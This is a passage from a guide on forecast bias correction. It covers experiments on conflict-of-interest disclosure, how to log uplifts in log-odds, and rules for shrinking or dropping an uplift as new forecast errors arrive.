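The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, acted as either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. The advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent a written suggestion to an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

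The table gives averages across the six jars, whose true average value was $18.16.

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

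Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, although their private estimates hardly changed. The typical gap between a suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50. The estimators allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and their errors grew by about 30%.

Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate either to offset the discount they expect or because they feel that misleading people is fairer once those people have been warned. Only the first reason has a close parallel in forecasting, where a forecaster may raise a number because users have said they will mark it down.

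The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, at $18.14. Participants tended to underestimate the jars, and the exaggerated advice happened to cancel this out. But the individual guesses were more scattered and further from the truth. A user who checked only the average error would have found no bias and missed the loss of accuracy.

This underestimation makes the experiment harder to interpret, because discounting the advice could move a guess away from the truth. Cain therefore reports a second experiment with 261 participants, in which 135 estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when nobody disclosed this and $255,394 when they had to disclose it by hand. Estimators now discounted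 the advice significantly, but disclosure affected payments in much the same way as with the jars.

Later laboratory results are mixed. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) notes that feedback, penalties and social norms softened the harmful effects of disclosure in some experiments, but argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. None of these experiments involved forecasters facing a published uplift, so they show that people can respond in this way, but not how often forecasters do.

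A user can check whether forecasters have responded to an announced uplift by comparing their forecasts from before and after the announcement against a mechanical baseline. If the forecasts drop relative to the baseline by about the size of the uplift, the forecasters are probably leaving the correction to the user.

### Keeping the correction in one place

Most of these problems are easier to manage if one person or team is responsible for the correction. If an analyst adds 0.41 to the log-odds of a 60% forecast and a manager who doesn't know this adds another 0.41, the result is 77% instead of 69%.

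Forecasters can correct for bias themselves and publish their best number, which users then leave alone, or they can supply an unadjusted number for the user to correct. The second arrangement usually works better when one user relies on several groups of forecasters, because the user can apply the same method to all of them. But scoring the unadjusted numbers for accuracy will tempt forecasters to adjust them. It is better to ask for both an unadjusted and a corrected number, as described earlier, and score the corrected one.

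Users of a public forecast have no say in what the forecasters include, so they start from the published number and estimate the bias that remains in it.

Whoever is responsible should write down the starting number before choosing an uplift, and should never overwrite it. Each later adjustment needs a line of its own, with the date and the reason. De Reyck and colleagues had to reconstruct Network Rail's early estimates because nobody had kept such a record. For the benchmark example, it might look like this:

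| Date | Entry | Change in log-odds | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Published median | – | 60% | Starting number |
| 12 January | Uplift | +0.41 | 69% | Half of the old bias of 1.19 thought absorbed, combined with four errors from 2025 |
| 12 January | 80% range | ±0.93 | 47–85% | Scatter of 0.68 and uncertainty of 0.26 about the bias |
| 15 January | Safety margin | +0.49 | 79% | Being unprepared costs three times as much |

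A later reader can see which number to score, which to plan with and what each already includes. HM Treasury similarly separates the figures for Option Spruce, putting the project's cost in the economic part of the business case and the contingency in the financial part.

### Shrinking or dropping the uplift

When an outcome arrives, the user should compare it with the published forecast, not the corrected one. If the benchmark score turns out to be 69%, the corrected forecast was exactly right, and a user who recorded an error of zero might decide the uplift was no longer needed. But the published 60% was still too low by about 0.4 in log-odds, and dropping the uplift would bring that error back.

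The user also has to decide how quickly old errors should lose their influence. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes a simple correction that averages a fixed number of the latest errors, using only those already known when the new forecast comes out. Anyone testing a correction on past data needs the same restriction, or the correction will look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

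Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, look at an even simpler rule that adds half of the latest error to the next forecast. They illustrate it with a classic set of monthly forecasts of air travel in 1953. The better of two forecasting methods had a mean squared error of 188, and averaging the two methods' forecasts reduced it to 150. Adding half of the previous month's error reduced it further, to 103.

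The best fraction to add is the correlation between one error and the next, which was about 0.54 in that example. Liu and Vasnev found that about 0.5 was a good starting point for forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, or when the latest available error was old. They warn that a correction estimated from data may not reduce the error at all. Many AI benchmark forecasts run for a year, so last year's errors alone may be an unreliable basis for a correction.

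The user can update the earlier weighted estimate in the same way. After the first year it was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Forecasters may change during the next year, so the user adds some uncertainty before using this estimate as the new prior. If the bias typically drifts by 0.3 a year, the standard deviation becomes √(0.26² + 0.3²) = 0.40, the same as at the start. The 0.3 is a judgement, and a larger figure gives new errors more weight.

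If the next four errors average 0.05, with the same spread as before, the uplift falls from 0.41 to 0.20. If the four after that average −0.10, it falls to 0.03. That would move a forecast of 60% by less than one percentage point, so the user can drop it. A sensible rule, set in advance, is to apply no uplift while the estimate is between −0.1 and 0.1, and to adjust forecasts downward if it falls below −0.1.

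If no outcomes arrive, the uplift should still shrink each year, because the errors it is based on are getting older. Halving it every year would reduce it from 0.41 to 0.20, then to 0.10, and below the threshold in the third year. The evidence that the uplift should shrink is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

If the forecasters announce a new method, or a widely read study reports their latest errors, the old estimate of their bias may no longer apply. The user should then return to a wide prior instead of updating the old estimate, and record the date and reason for the change. Errors from before that date should get little weight until new outcomes show whether the bias remains.
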